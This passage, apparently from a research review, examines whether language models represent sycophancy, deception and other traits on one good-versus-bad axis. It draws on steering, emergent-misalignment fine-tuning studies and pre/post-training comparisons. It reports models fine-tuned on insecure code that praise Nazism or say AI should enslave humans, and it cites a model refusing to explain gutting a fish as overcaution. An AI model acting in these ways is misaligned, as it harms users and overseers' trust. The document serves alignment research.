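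Steering with all three features raised the average score on 12 invented situations from 1.38 to 2.15, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher scores mean worse choices. The model became more willing to report a colleague's error for its own advantage (from 2 to 4), to claim credit for a team's work (from 2 to 4) and to retaliate against an insult (from 2 to 3.4). The scores on both questions about deception stayed at 1.

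Berg and Lulla conclude that exploitation and deception may use separate pathways. Their other test of deception adds little support, because the model's answers in a game about misleading another player didn't change when a prompt told it to be deeply Machiavellian. The two deception questions are better evidence, because the same prompt raised the average over the 12 situations to 4.83, which is possible only if both deception questions rose to at least 3. The questions can therefore detect deception, and they detected none under steering. But two questions that start at the bottom of the scale could easily miss a small effect.

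The features also had different effects when steered one at a time. The manipulation feature increased exploitation but not aggression or callousness, while the feature for acting without consequences increased both aggression and callousness. The paper describes the combined effect as greater than the sum of the separate effects, but the separate effects it reports add up to 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the combination. The features therefore seem roughly additive on average, which fits separate contributions better than a single switch for bad character.

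Steering the other way did not make the model consistently better. It endorsed harm in 36 to 40 percent of moral dilemmas, up from 20 percent. If the traits lay on a single axis from good to bad character, that share should have fallen.

### Suppressing one trait while keeping another

Often an auditor wants to change two traits in different ways, for example to keep a model warm while making it less sycophantic. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, analyze this problem mathematically. They assume that a trait's score changes almost linearly with movement along that trait's direction. In a simplified version, the auditor adds the direction for trait *i* and subtracts λ times the direction for trait *j*. Both have length one, and α is their cosine. The movements along the two directions are then

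trait *i*: 1 − λα,  trait *j*: α − λ.

If the directions are at right angles, λ = 1 lowers trait *j* by one unit and keeps all the gain in trait *i*. At a cosine of 0.5, the same reduction takes λ = 1.5 and leaves only a quarter of the gain. At 0.8, it takes λ = 1.8, and trait *i* ends up 0.44 units below where it started. Suppressing one trait while keeping another gets harder the more closely their directions align. This could be why Ogasawara and colleagues lost so much warmth when they reduced sycophancy.

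The result depends on each behavior responding only to its own measured direction. The doubting personas are a counterexample, since they reduced sycophancy in Gemma without moving the activations away from the sycophancy direction. Ma and colleagues' main experiments test whether their personality scores are stable when prompts change, so they don't settle how well the theorem describes real steering.

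### Cross-effects that pass through the text

A large, repeatable cross-effect doesn't prove that two traits share a representation, because what a language model has already written affects what it writes next. If steering makes it open with "This is a brilliant essay", it may then invent strengths that the essay lacks. A judge would find more deception, although the steering may have directly changed only the model's tendency to praise.

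The auditor can test whether steering changes a second trait directly or through the text the model has already written. In the invented matrix, steering toward sycophancy raised deception by 4 points. The auditor has the unsteered model continue answers that the steered model began, then has the steered model continue openings written without steering. If deception rises by 3 points in the first case and 1 point in the second, most of the effect comes from the text already written.

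Measuring the effect before the model has written anything also rules out the influence of its earlier output. Kelkar and colleagues did this by comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers. In *SteeringSafety*, answers to the morality and bias questions were limited to one token, so earlier output can't explain those changes. The sycophancy answers could be up to 64 tokens long, so earlier output may explain some of that effect.

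An immediate effect can still arise without a shared representation, because later layers use what earlier layers compute. For example, steering might make the model treat the user as fragile, and later layers might respond by both flattering the user and hiding bad news. The auditor can check for this by tracking the deception score from layer to layer. If the sycophancy and deception directions are at right angles where the steering happens, but the deception score starts to rise several layers later, the model is probably computing one from the other.

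## What training on narrow bad behavior shows about a shared direction

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a small dataset, doesn't require researchers to pick a direction first, as steering does. They can teach a model one kind of bad behavior and see what else gets worse. If the model represented every bad behavior separately, only the one in the dataset should change.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, paired with answers that contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80 percent of new requests. It also gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazi ideology or claiming that AI should enslave humans. The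 original model never did this. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent. The rate also depends on the questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) points out that GPT-4o's rate was only 6 percent on a broader set of 48 questions.

This effect is called emergent misalignment. Training on code changed answers about politics, so it must have changed something the model uses for both. That could be a representation of good and bad, but it could also be a character the model plays, or a guess about what the person answering intends.

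Betley and colleagues favor intent as the explanation for the broad misalignment, because it did not appear when the user in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code for purposes such as teaching. But Nadaf could not reproduce this contrast in the answers of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. Training on the educational version led to misaligned answers at least as often as training on the original insecure code (4.5 to 8.0 percent, against 1.8 to 5.2 percent).

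Models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned but usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models that Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned to accept harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned. If one axis controlled both broad misalignment and acceptance of harmful requests, the two should have increased together.

### Similar directions in differently trained models

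In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) looked for the common factor inside models fine-tuned on narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. For each model, they took the difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers. In a talk on the work, they report that the vectors from differently trained models had cosines above 0.8. Ablating one of these vectors also realigned models trained on other datasets.

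By the earlier formula, a cosine of 0.8 means the shared part of each vector is twice as long as the specific part. Some of that similarity is expected, because every vector contrasts answers judged bad with answers judged good. The ablation result is stronger evidence of a shared direction, because a vector from one model changed how another behaved.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, traced the overlap to particular attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then ranked each copy's heads by how far the heads pushed activations toward misalignment. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies. Restoring the original outputs of each copy's top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 38.9 to 22.9 percent for medicine,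 from 50.7 to 12.5 percent for finance and from 41.7 to 11.1 percent for sports. Restoring random heads in the same layers had much less effect. However, the test used only nine prompts, and all three datasets consist of reckless advice, so the overlap is limited evidence on whether sycophancy and deception share a mechanism.

Nadaf asked whether the shared structure existed before the harmful training. He had the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers twice, once after a prompt that called the speaker dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that called the speaker careful. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations had to come from the prompt's description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, he kept the four main dimensions of these differences. These sets of dimensions overlapped across subjects far more than random sets would (0.513 on a scale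 from 0 to 1, against 0.0008).

Removing these dimensions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random dimensions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding these dimensions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. But removing them also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on, so they may encode a general ability to play reckless characters. When Nadaf removed them only after training, misalignment fell by just 36 percent, so much of it apparently doesn't depend on these dimensions once the model has learned it.

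### Why models learn the general solution

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit its data by giving bad advice on medical questions and behaving normally otherwise. Soligo and colleagues found that this narrow solution exists but is hard to reach. After ordinary training on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not separate the two behaviors. The model still became generally misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad, and with less bad data it learned neither behavior well.

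The researchers confined the bad advice to medicine by penalizing the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on questions outside medicine. KL divergence measures how far the two models' predicted word probabilities differ. With this penalty, the fine-tuned model gave bad advice on up to 65 percent of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general ones.

One way they compared the two solutions was by efficiency, meaning how low the training loss (the model's error in predicting the training answers) gets for a given size of change to the model. They scaled each learned change up and down and recorded the loss at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller change.

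Stability is how well a solution survives disturbance. They replaced *x* with

√(1 − ε²) *x* + ε*y*,

where *y* is noise at right angles to *x*. If *y* is as long as *x*, the total length stays the same. At ε = 0.6, for example, the result contains 0.8 of the learned change and 0.6 of the noise. Loss rose faster for the narrow solution at every level of noise. The narrow solution also didn't last without the penalty: when they removed it and kept training, the model became generally misaligned. In a further comparison, the general solution changed the model's predictions on ordinary pretraining text more than a narrow change of the same size.

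One possible reason is that a narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others. Suppose a generally misaligned model gives every bad training answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 (−ln 0.5). A narrow model does the same on 19 of 20 questions but misclassifies the last as nonmedical and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.001. That one error raises its average loss to 1.00. This hypothesis doesn't explain why the model has such a convenient general solution. Soligo and colleagues caution that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they haven't tested whether the measures predict how other training will generalize.

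For an auditor, the existence of both a narrow and a general solution matters more than which one training produces. The model can separate bad medical advice from bad behavior in general, even though ordinary training doesn't make it do so. Emergent misalignment therefore shows that a shared direction is easy to use, but not that the model lacks separate ones.

### Features for bad characters and for the assistant

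Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. Of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features, they examined the 1,000 whose activity rose most and picked the ten that best controlled misalignment when steered. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones they examined. Several of the others concern sarcasm or satire.

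These features don't all produce the same bad behavior. The table gives percentage scores for four kinds of bad behavior in GPT-4o when it is either steered with one feature or fine-tuned on one dataset.

| Change to GPT-4o | Illegal recommendations | Invented facts | Factual errors | Harm to vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered with "toxic persona" | 54 | 16 | 0 | 34 |
| Steered with "sarcasm/satire" | 43 | 81 | 22 | 59 |
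| Trained on obviously wrong health advice | 96 | 100 | 84 | 88 |
| Trained on insecure code | 14 | 68 | 12 | 22 |

The toxic persona feature leads to more illegal recommendations than the other feature but far fewer invented facts. If the two features only moved the model different distances along one axis, the one that moved it further should score higher in every column. The toxic persona feature also scores higher than training on insecure code in some columns and lower in others.

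*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) seems to give more support to a single axis. It measures how fine-tuning on 13 datasets changed behaviors such as hallucination, sycophancy and deception, and one component accounted for 77.5 percent of the variance in the pooled results. But part of that share may reflect how much the training changed each model overall, since a model that hardly changed would score low on every behavior however many mechanisms were involved.

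In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), OpenAI later examined the features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice and found that many of them concern giving advice or answering questions. Turning one of them back up lowered misalignment to below 1 percent in every misaligned model tested. That feature is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and it seems to represent the usual assistant persona.

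Steering had asymmetric effects, which is a reason to doubt that the bad-persona and assistant features are two ends of one axis. Adding the bad-persona features caused misalignment, and subtracting them reduced it. Many of the assistant features could realign a misaligned model, but subtracting them from the original model did little to misalign it. Steering down the main assistant feature made answers creative and whimsical rather than bad. Finding two sets of features doesn't by itself rule out one axis. Features in a sparse autoencoder normally have activity of zero or more, so an axis from good to bad would have to appear as two features, one for each end.

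The assistant features seem to suppress misalignment, but removing them doesn't seem to cause it on its own. On a single good-versus-bad axis, subtracting the good end would be the same as adding the bad end. Two partly related dimensions therefore fit better, one for bad characters and one for acting as the assistant. Nadaf's results also suggest this. His reckless-speaker structure had a cosine of 0.565 with the assistant direction, yet it still prevented all misalignment after he removed the part lying along that direction.

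*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found both sets of features in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The bad features again differed in kind. In Gemma 2, one of the strongest produced fantasies of being worshipped, another produced rigid rules about gender, and a third produced calls for mass mobilization. The features that most strongly caused misalignment were not always the best at reversing it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the strongest feature did not consistently realign the fine-tuned models.

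### Where the directions diverge

The agreement between directions may depend on the format of the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares directions from versions of two 32-billion-parameter models, each version trained on a different dataset. Directions from the versions trained on advice and general chat had high cosines with one another but low, sometimes negative, cosines with directions from the versions trained on code. Ablating the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned, while ablating the model's own direction made it less misaligned.

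This conflicts with the talk by Soligo and colleagues, which includes insecure code among the datasets that lead to the same direction. The code format could explain at least some of the difference. Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply as Python code, so what the models learned was partly tied to code. A direction extracted from them might therefore reflect the code format as well as misalignment.

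An unfinished analysis of six fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, circulated online, supports two readings. One passage attributes 60 to 80 percent of the similarity among the vectors to a dominant shared component, while the conclusion describes several independent mechanisms. The vectors from two models trained separately on bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.85, but the cosine between medical advice and profanity was −0.24. Low cosines are hard to interpret here because the vectors came from slightly different layers. The profanity and malice vectors also steered the advice-trained models fairly well, despite pointing in different directions from the medical advice vectors. The draft is weak evidence for either reading, but it is a reason to test more varied kinds of misalignment.

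Another informal analysis suggests that a direction found by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning could reflect fine-tuning in general. It measured the activations of several models playing dozens of roles and found that fine-tuning mostly moved all the roles the same way. A control model that stayed aligned showed the same kind of shift. How much further the assistant role moved than the other roles was a better indicator of misalignment.

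The best control is a model trained on good answers in the same subject, which Vetter and colleagues used to find their features. Nadaf instead removed the shift common to the three misaligned models he compared. The similarity of what remained was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of matching size. This makes a purely generic shift unlikely, although random changes are a weaker comparison than harmless training.

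### Whether a "goodness" direction is grounds for hope

If bad behaviors are linked in a model's representations, good ones might be too. Training on some good behaviors could then improve the rest, which would help because developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet. In an encouraging result from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove the measured misalignment from a model trained on insecure code.

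Such rapid recovery may sometimes result from a difference in answer length. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw it in a model trained on risky financial advice, but the safe answers they used were much longer than the risky ones. The rapid recovery largely disappeared once they matched the lengths.

Other evidence comes from training on good behavior. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes taking a model with no safety training and training it on just two safety categories, harassment and illegal acts. The model also improved on categories that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits also improved behavior in other domains. However, improvement across safety categories could come from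 a general habit of declining risky requests. A better test would include cases where the good answer is to help with something that sounds dangerous, or to tell users something they don't want to hear.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably be catastrophic, accept that emergent misalignment is mildly good news for weaker systems. Their online essay *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* gives two reasons it shouldn't reassure anyone about much stronger systems.

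Their first objection is that the model's "goodness" direction probably doesn't match real goodness. It might, for instance, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. As a sign of this mismatch, they cite a model that refused to explain how to gut a fish. Such small errors may hardly matter in ordinary use but become serious when a powerful system pushes as far as it can in one direction.

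Suppose pleasing people is good up to a point. A direction scores each answer by how much it pleases people, *a*, while the answer's true value is *a* − *a*²/10. When *a* is 1, the score is 1 and the true value is 0.9, so they nearly agree. The true value peaks at 2.5 when *a* is 5, then falls to zero when *a* is 10, while the score keeps rising. A researcher who tested only answers with *a* below 1 would find an almost perfect correlation between score and true value.

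Researchers could test for this by generating many answers to each question, choosing the one that scores highest on the direction, and having people rate it. They would repeat this with 10, 100 and 1,000 answers per question, including questions where honesty and approval conflict. If the ratings stopped rising while the scores continued to climb, that would support the objection. If the ratings kept rising too, the direction would look more trustworthy over that range, but a superhuman system could optimize far beyond it. Steering harder is a poor substitute for this test because the model in Nadaf's experiments became incoherent at high strengths.

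The second objection is that a model can have a concept of goodness that doesn't control its behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares note that light tuning can make the same model profess virtue or vice, and that what matters is whatever selects between these personas. Gilg and colleagues found a preference vector in Gemma that supports part of this objection. When the model played a sadist, harmful answers scored higher on that vector than benign ones.

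Evidence against the second objection would have to come from how the model behaves without steering. A goodness direction would need to predict the model's behavior across personas, under pressure, and when misbehaving would help it complete its task. Removing the direction should also make the model behave worse in those situations, and fine-tuning on a few thousand bad examples should no longer reverse its behavior.

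## Repeating the tests before and after post-training

Fine-tuning on a few thousand bad examples can shift many behaviors at once, and every chatbot has already gone through much longer training. Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant through post-training. The model first imitates example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from pairs of better and worse answers (preference optimization), and often finishes with reinforcement learning. An overlap between two trait directions in the finished chatbot could have arisen during any of these stages or during pretraining.

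### What merging and inheritance predict

Post-training might merge traits. The answers it rewards tend to be honest, polite and harmless at once, so the model could learn one variable for good conduct and make each trait depend on it. Alternatively, the traits might already overlap after pretraining, because people write about cruelty, rudeness and dishonesty as related. Post-training would then mostly change which character the model plays.

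The table gives invented results for ten bad traits, with the same cosine *c* between every pair of directions. Without centering, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + 9*c*)/10. The last row is the average increase in AUC across traits from adding a trait's score to a valence score.

| Measure | Base model | Chatbot, if traits merged | Chatbot, if it inherited the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
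| Cosine between traits | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Share of the first component | 28% | 55% | 28% |
| Gain over valence alone | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Merging should also make the cosines between good and bad traits more negative. Post-training could even make some trait directions less similar, for example by rewarding warm answers and penalizing flattering ones.

None of these measures depends on how much of a trait the chatbot shows. Post-training can make a model far less rude and cruel without changing the angle between the rudeness and cruelty directions. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked chatbots' scores on seven fixed trait directions during further fine-tuning, and one component accounted for 78.6 percent of the variance in how the scores moved. Because the directions were fixed, the angles between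 them couldn't change, so this result doesn't show that the directions merged. In two of the four models, harmless training on math problems also moved the scores in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far.

The same seven directions do overlap as we would expect if they shared a good-versus-bad axis. In every model, desirable traits had positive cosines with one another, as did undesirable traits, while cosines between the two groups ranged from −0.20 to −0.45. But Nghiem and colleagues measured these cosines only in post-trained models, so either hypothesis could explain them.

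### Trait directions during pretraining

A post-trained model can inherit trait directions only if the base model has them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found them in OLMo-3 very early in pretraining, and they may form even earlier, since the recipe can't find a direction until the model writes coherent text. The evil vector reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion of roughly 6 trillion tokens, while the humorous vector was still weak at the end of pretraining.

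At 21 billion tokens, the three bad traits (evil, sycophantic and impolite) were all fairly easy to steer, while humor was harder. One shared badness component could produce that pattern, but the difficulty of writing jokes seems the more likely reason.

The trait vectors kept changing direction during training. At the earliest usable checkpoint, a trait's vector had a cosine of only about 0.3 with its final version. Some of the later rise in cosine may come from the vectors becoming less noisy, because early models produce fewer usable examples.

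On a two-dimensional map of all the vectors, the evil and impolite vectors shifted in parallel, while the sycophantic vector stayed near its starting place. If all three mainly reflected one developing sense of badness, the sycophantic vector should have moved too. The parallel shift is harder to interpret because the evil and impolite contrast sets resemble each other. The evil character is contrasted with a "natural helper" devoted to human wellbeing, and the impolite one with someone warm, patient and attentive, so both vectors compare an unkind person with a caring one. The map also uses distances, so two vectors that only grow longer together can appear to move together unless the vectors are first scaled to the same length.

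### Steering a chatbot with its base model's vectors

Vectors from the base model, including those from early in pretraining, still steered OLMo-3 after each stage of post-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the directions and only adjusts how strongly the model expresses them.

After supervised fine-tuning, the impolite vector had less effect, but the other three had more. The evil and sycophantic vectors weakened only after preference optimization, and reinforcement learning did little to reduce the effects further. If post-training mainly reduced one variable for bad conduct, the three bad traits should have weakened together. But this is only weak evidence against a single axis, because each stage uses different data. The supervised fine-tuning data consists largely of polite examples, which counter rudeness more directly than they counter flattery.

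A second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results with one large exception. Its vectors worked from the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4 percent of the way through pretraining, and mostly transferred to the chatbot. But evil vectors taken before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chatbot. Vectors from pretraining may therefore transfer for one trait and not another, even within one model.

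The transfer tests measured only how strongly each vector steered its own trait, so they can't show whether post-training changed the separation between traits. Suppose an impolite vector raised impoliteness by 40 points both before and after post-training, but raised evil by 5 points in the base model and by 35 in the chatbot. The two traits would have largely merged, but a test that scored only impoliteness would show no change.

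The control vectors also don't rule out a single good-versus-bad axis. In the base model, the real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of random directions and of directions built from shuffled labels. So an arbitrary push of the same size would not have the same effect, but a push toward general badness might. An early vector can steer well even when its cosine with the final one is only 0.3, so the steering could come from a component that several traits share.

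### Default traits and steerable traits

Post-training also helps determine which traits a chatbot shows without steering. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) classified 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A trait counted as a default if a judge scored it at 70 or more out of 100 without steering and the strongest steering added at most 10 points. It counted as steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. The remaining traits resisted steering.

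The default traits were mostly good ones. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness and collaboration, were defaults in both models. So were six of the 17 traits chosen for a therapist's manner, including empathy and trustworthiness. A psychologist who had not seen the results called all six desirable, and none of the ten traits the psychologist called undesirable was a default. Steering had the largest effects on styles such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy.

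The two models differed more on 19 general traits. Qwen had 16 steerable traits and three defaults, while gpt-oss had seven steerable traits, seven defaults and five traits it resisted. A model sometimes resists a trait because it refuses to write the bad examples needed to extract a direction. Zeng and colleagues found that such a trait can still have a usable direction, so a failed extraction doesn't show that post-training erased the trait.

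This pattern fits the idea that developers reward a set of good traits together, but it doesn't show that the model represents them as a single trait. A model can be empathetic and resourceful in every answer for separate reasons. The study included no base models, so some defaults may have come from pretraining. A trait that already scores 90 out of 100 can gain at most 10 points, which partly explains why defaults seem hard to steer.

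The researchers then steered Qwen with two of the general traits at once, testing all 171 pairs. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its best score when steered alone. A pair was dominant if only one trait fell by more than 20 points, and destructive if both did.

| Traits in the pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
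|---|---|---|---|
| Two defaults | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One default, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable | 35 | 45 | 40 |

All 40 destructive pairs combined two steerable traits. This may have nothing to do with how the traits are related, because a default trait appears without steering and is therefore more likely to survive a disturbance. Adding two vectors of equal length at right angles also moves the activations 1.4 times as far as adding one, which might damage the answers regardless of which traits are combined. The study did not use random vectors to measure that damage.

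The pairs could still be used to test the evaluative axis. If one axis accounted for most of these vectors' effects, two bad traits should strengthen each other, and a good trait should cancel a bad one. Sorting the 171 pairs by whether their traits are both good, both bad or opposed would test these predictions, provided that random vectors were the baseline.

### Comparing a base model with its chatbot directly

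A chatbot starts from its base model's weights and largely keeps the same coordinates, so cosines between directions in the two models can be meaningful, unlike cosines between directions in unrelated models.

*The Assistant Axis* compares role vectors from the base model and the chatbot versions of Gemma 2 27B. The first three components of the role vectors had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 between the two models, and the default assistant was at one end of the first component in both. Vectors for the same role had cosines above 0.99, but much of that match may come from features that all answers share, because a role vector is an average activation, not a difference between two averages. The components are better evidence because the researchers subtracted the average role vector before computing them.

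Both models read answers that the chatbot had written. The text of a bard's answers differs from that of an engineer's, and any competent model should detect the difference. The result shows that the base model distinguishes the same kinds of text, but not that the same distinctions would structure its own behavior.

A steering test partly addresses this. The researchers took the Assistant Axis from the chatbot versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base models, which then continued openings such as "My job is to". Steering toward the assistant end made the base models describe themselves more often as therapists and consultants, and less often as people with a religious or spiritual purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

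So the axis had a related meaning before post-training, though not simply a moral one. The same steering made Gemma less likely to call itself anxious or impatient, but also less likely to call itself energetic or outgoing. It made Llama less likely to mention being creative or curious. Steering toward general goodness should not have made the models less likely to describe themselves with these positive traits.

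*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with two post-trained versions. The direction separating true statements from false ones hardly changed. Probes built on the base model classified statements in the chatbot about as accurately as the chatbot's own probes, and their accuracy differed by less than 4 percentage points on six datasets. Other directions may not survive post-training as well.

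The base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with the chatbot's. Ablating the chatbot's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 1 percent, while ablating the base model's direction in the chatbot left them at 95 percent.

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, but the direction they found in the base model may have represented mostly harm, which Zhao and colleagues found to be separate from refusal. Du and colleagues contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, and the base model refused only 21 percent of the harmful ones. An auditor would run into the same problem with any trait that a base model seldom shows. Du and colleagues also picked the most effective layer and token position for each model, and a difference in either could lower the cosine similarity between the two models' directions.

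The closest thing to a full comparison is a study of emotions. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotions from three sizes of Gemma 2, before and after post-training. It ran the same stories through all six models, without chat formatting.

| Size | First component's share, base | First component's share, chatbot | Correlation with human valence, base | Correlation with human valence, chatbot |
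|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 31.6% | 31.9% | 0.711 | 0.764 |
| 9B | 29.8% | 29.2% | 0.715 | 0.777 |
| 27B | 26.7% | 27.3% | 0.720 | 0.772 |

The tables of cosines between emotions from before and after post-training agreed at above 0.99, where 1 would mean identical tables. The first component's share changed by less than one percentage point at every model size. Its correlation with valence rose at every size, but by only 0.05 or 0.06, below the 0.15 that Hollowell had set in advance as the smallest change that would count. Merging should have produced larger changes, so for emotions the evidence favors inheritance.

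Some of the stability may come from the wording of the stories, which post-training doesn't change. In one of Hollowell's checks, word counts alone matched emotions across two separate sets of stories about as well as the models' vectors did. As further evidence for inheritance, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) cites emotion patterns in Claude that largely survived post-training and a welfare-related valence axis in Qwen3-4B before instruction tuning.

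As of December 2026, no study appears to have reported cosines between behavioral trait directions both before and after post-training. The emotion results can't substitute for that comparison, because post-training targets flattery and rudeness far more directly than it targets the difference between two emotions in a story.

### A procedure for comparing stages

OLMo-3 is a good model for an auditor to use in this test because its developers released the base model and the version from each stage of post-training.

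1. Choose about ten traits, including some good ones and some neutral ones such as formality. Use the same prompts and layer at every stage, and decide in advance how large a change would count as merging.

2. Have every version read one fixed set of answers as plain text, and extract a direction for each trait. Then repeat the extraction on answers that each version writes itself. The first comparison shows whether the model represents the same text differently, while the second also includes changes in what it writes.

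3. Carry the base model's directions over to the later versions, and the later directions back to the base model. Test each direction on all the traits, not only its own.

4. Correct for changes in the length of the activations. Cosines don't depend on overall length, but projection scores and steering do. Average lengths differed about 80-fold among the models that Nghiem and colleagues compared, and they also change greatly during pretraining. The auditor can divide scores by the typical length at each stage and set steering strength as a fraction of it.

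5. Estimate each direction's reliability at each stage by splitting the prompts in half, and correct the cosines accordingly.

6. Measure incremental validity on the same human-labeled answers at every stage, using a valence axis rebuilt for that stage. If each version wrote its own answers, the chatbot might show so little sycophancy that no score could predict it well.

7. Resample the prompts to get an interval for the change between stages, drawing the same prompts for every version. When Hollowell compared model sizes by resampling the same emotions for each, the standard errors were about a quarter of those from a test that treated the models as independent.

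The fifth step matters because directions are often easier to extract from models that follow instructions. Suppose two traits have a cosine of 0.30 in the base model, where both directions have a reliability of 0.50, and 0.48 in the chatbot, where both have a reliability of 0.80. Correcting for reliability gives a cosine of 0.60 in both models, so the raw cosine rose because post-training reduced the noise, not because it merged the traits.

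Refusals can mislead the auditor in two ways. First, a chatbot may refuse to write the worst examples, which leaves milder ones and changes what the direction measures. A base model asked for evil answers might describe torture, while the chatbot trained from it describes only petty theft. Second, refusals among the examples of good behavior add a shared component to every bad trait's direction. Base models refuse far less often, so the cosines between trait directions will rise after post-training even if the traits haven't merged. The auditor should remove refusals at every stage and match the severity of the remaining examples.

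Nghiem and colleagues avoided the need for bad answers by reading the activations at the last token of the prompt. But this method measures how the model responds to an instruction, which may differ from how it represents the behavior.

Chat format is another confound, because a chatbot's input normally has special markers around each turn, while a base model's input is plain text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted their vectors from plain text and then steered the chatbots in chat format. They also retuned the steering strength for the post-trained models, so the sizes of the effects before and after post-training aren't directly comparable. The auditor can test the chatbot in both formats. If the directions for two traits have a cosine of 0.5 in chat format but 0.2 in plain text, the assistant's role is probably adding a component to both directions, and the underlying traits may not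 have changed.

Directions carried over from the base model help interpret any rise that survives these checks. If they still separate sycophancy from deception in the chatbot, the model has kept the old distinction, and the new directions also capture something else. If neither the old directions nor a probe trained on the chatbot can separate the two traits, merging is the better explanation.
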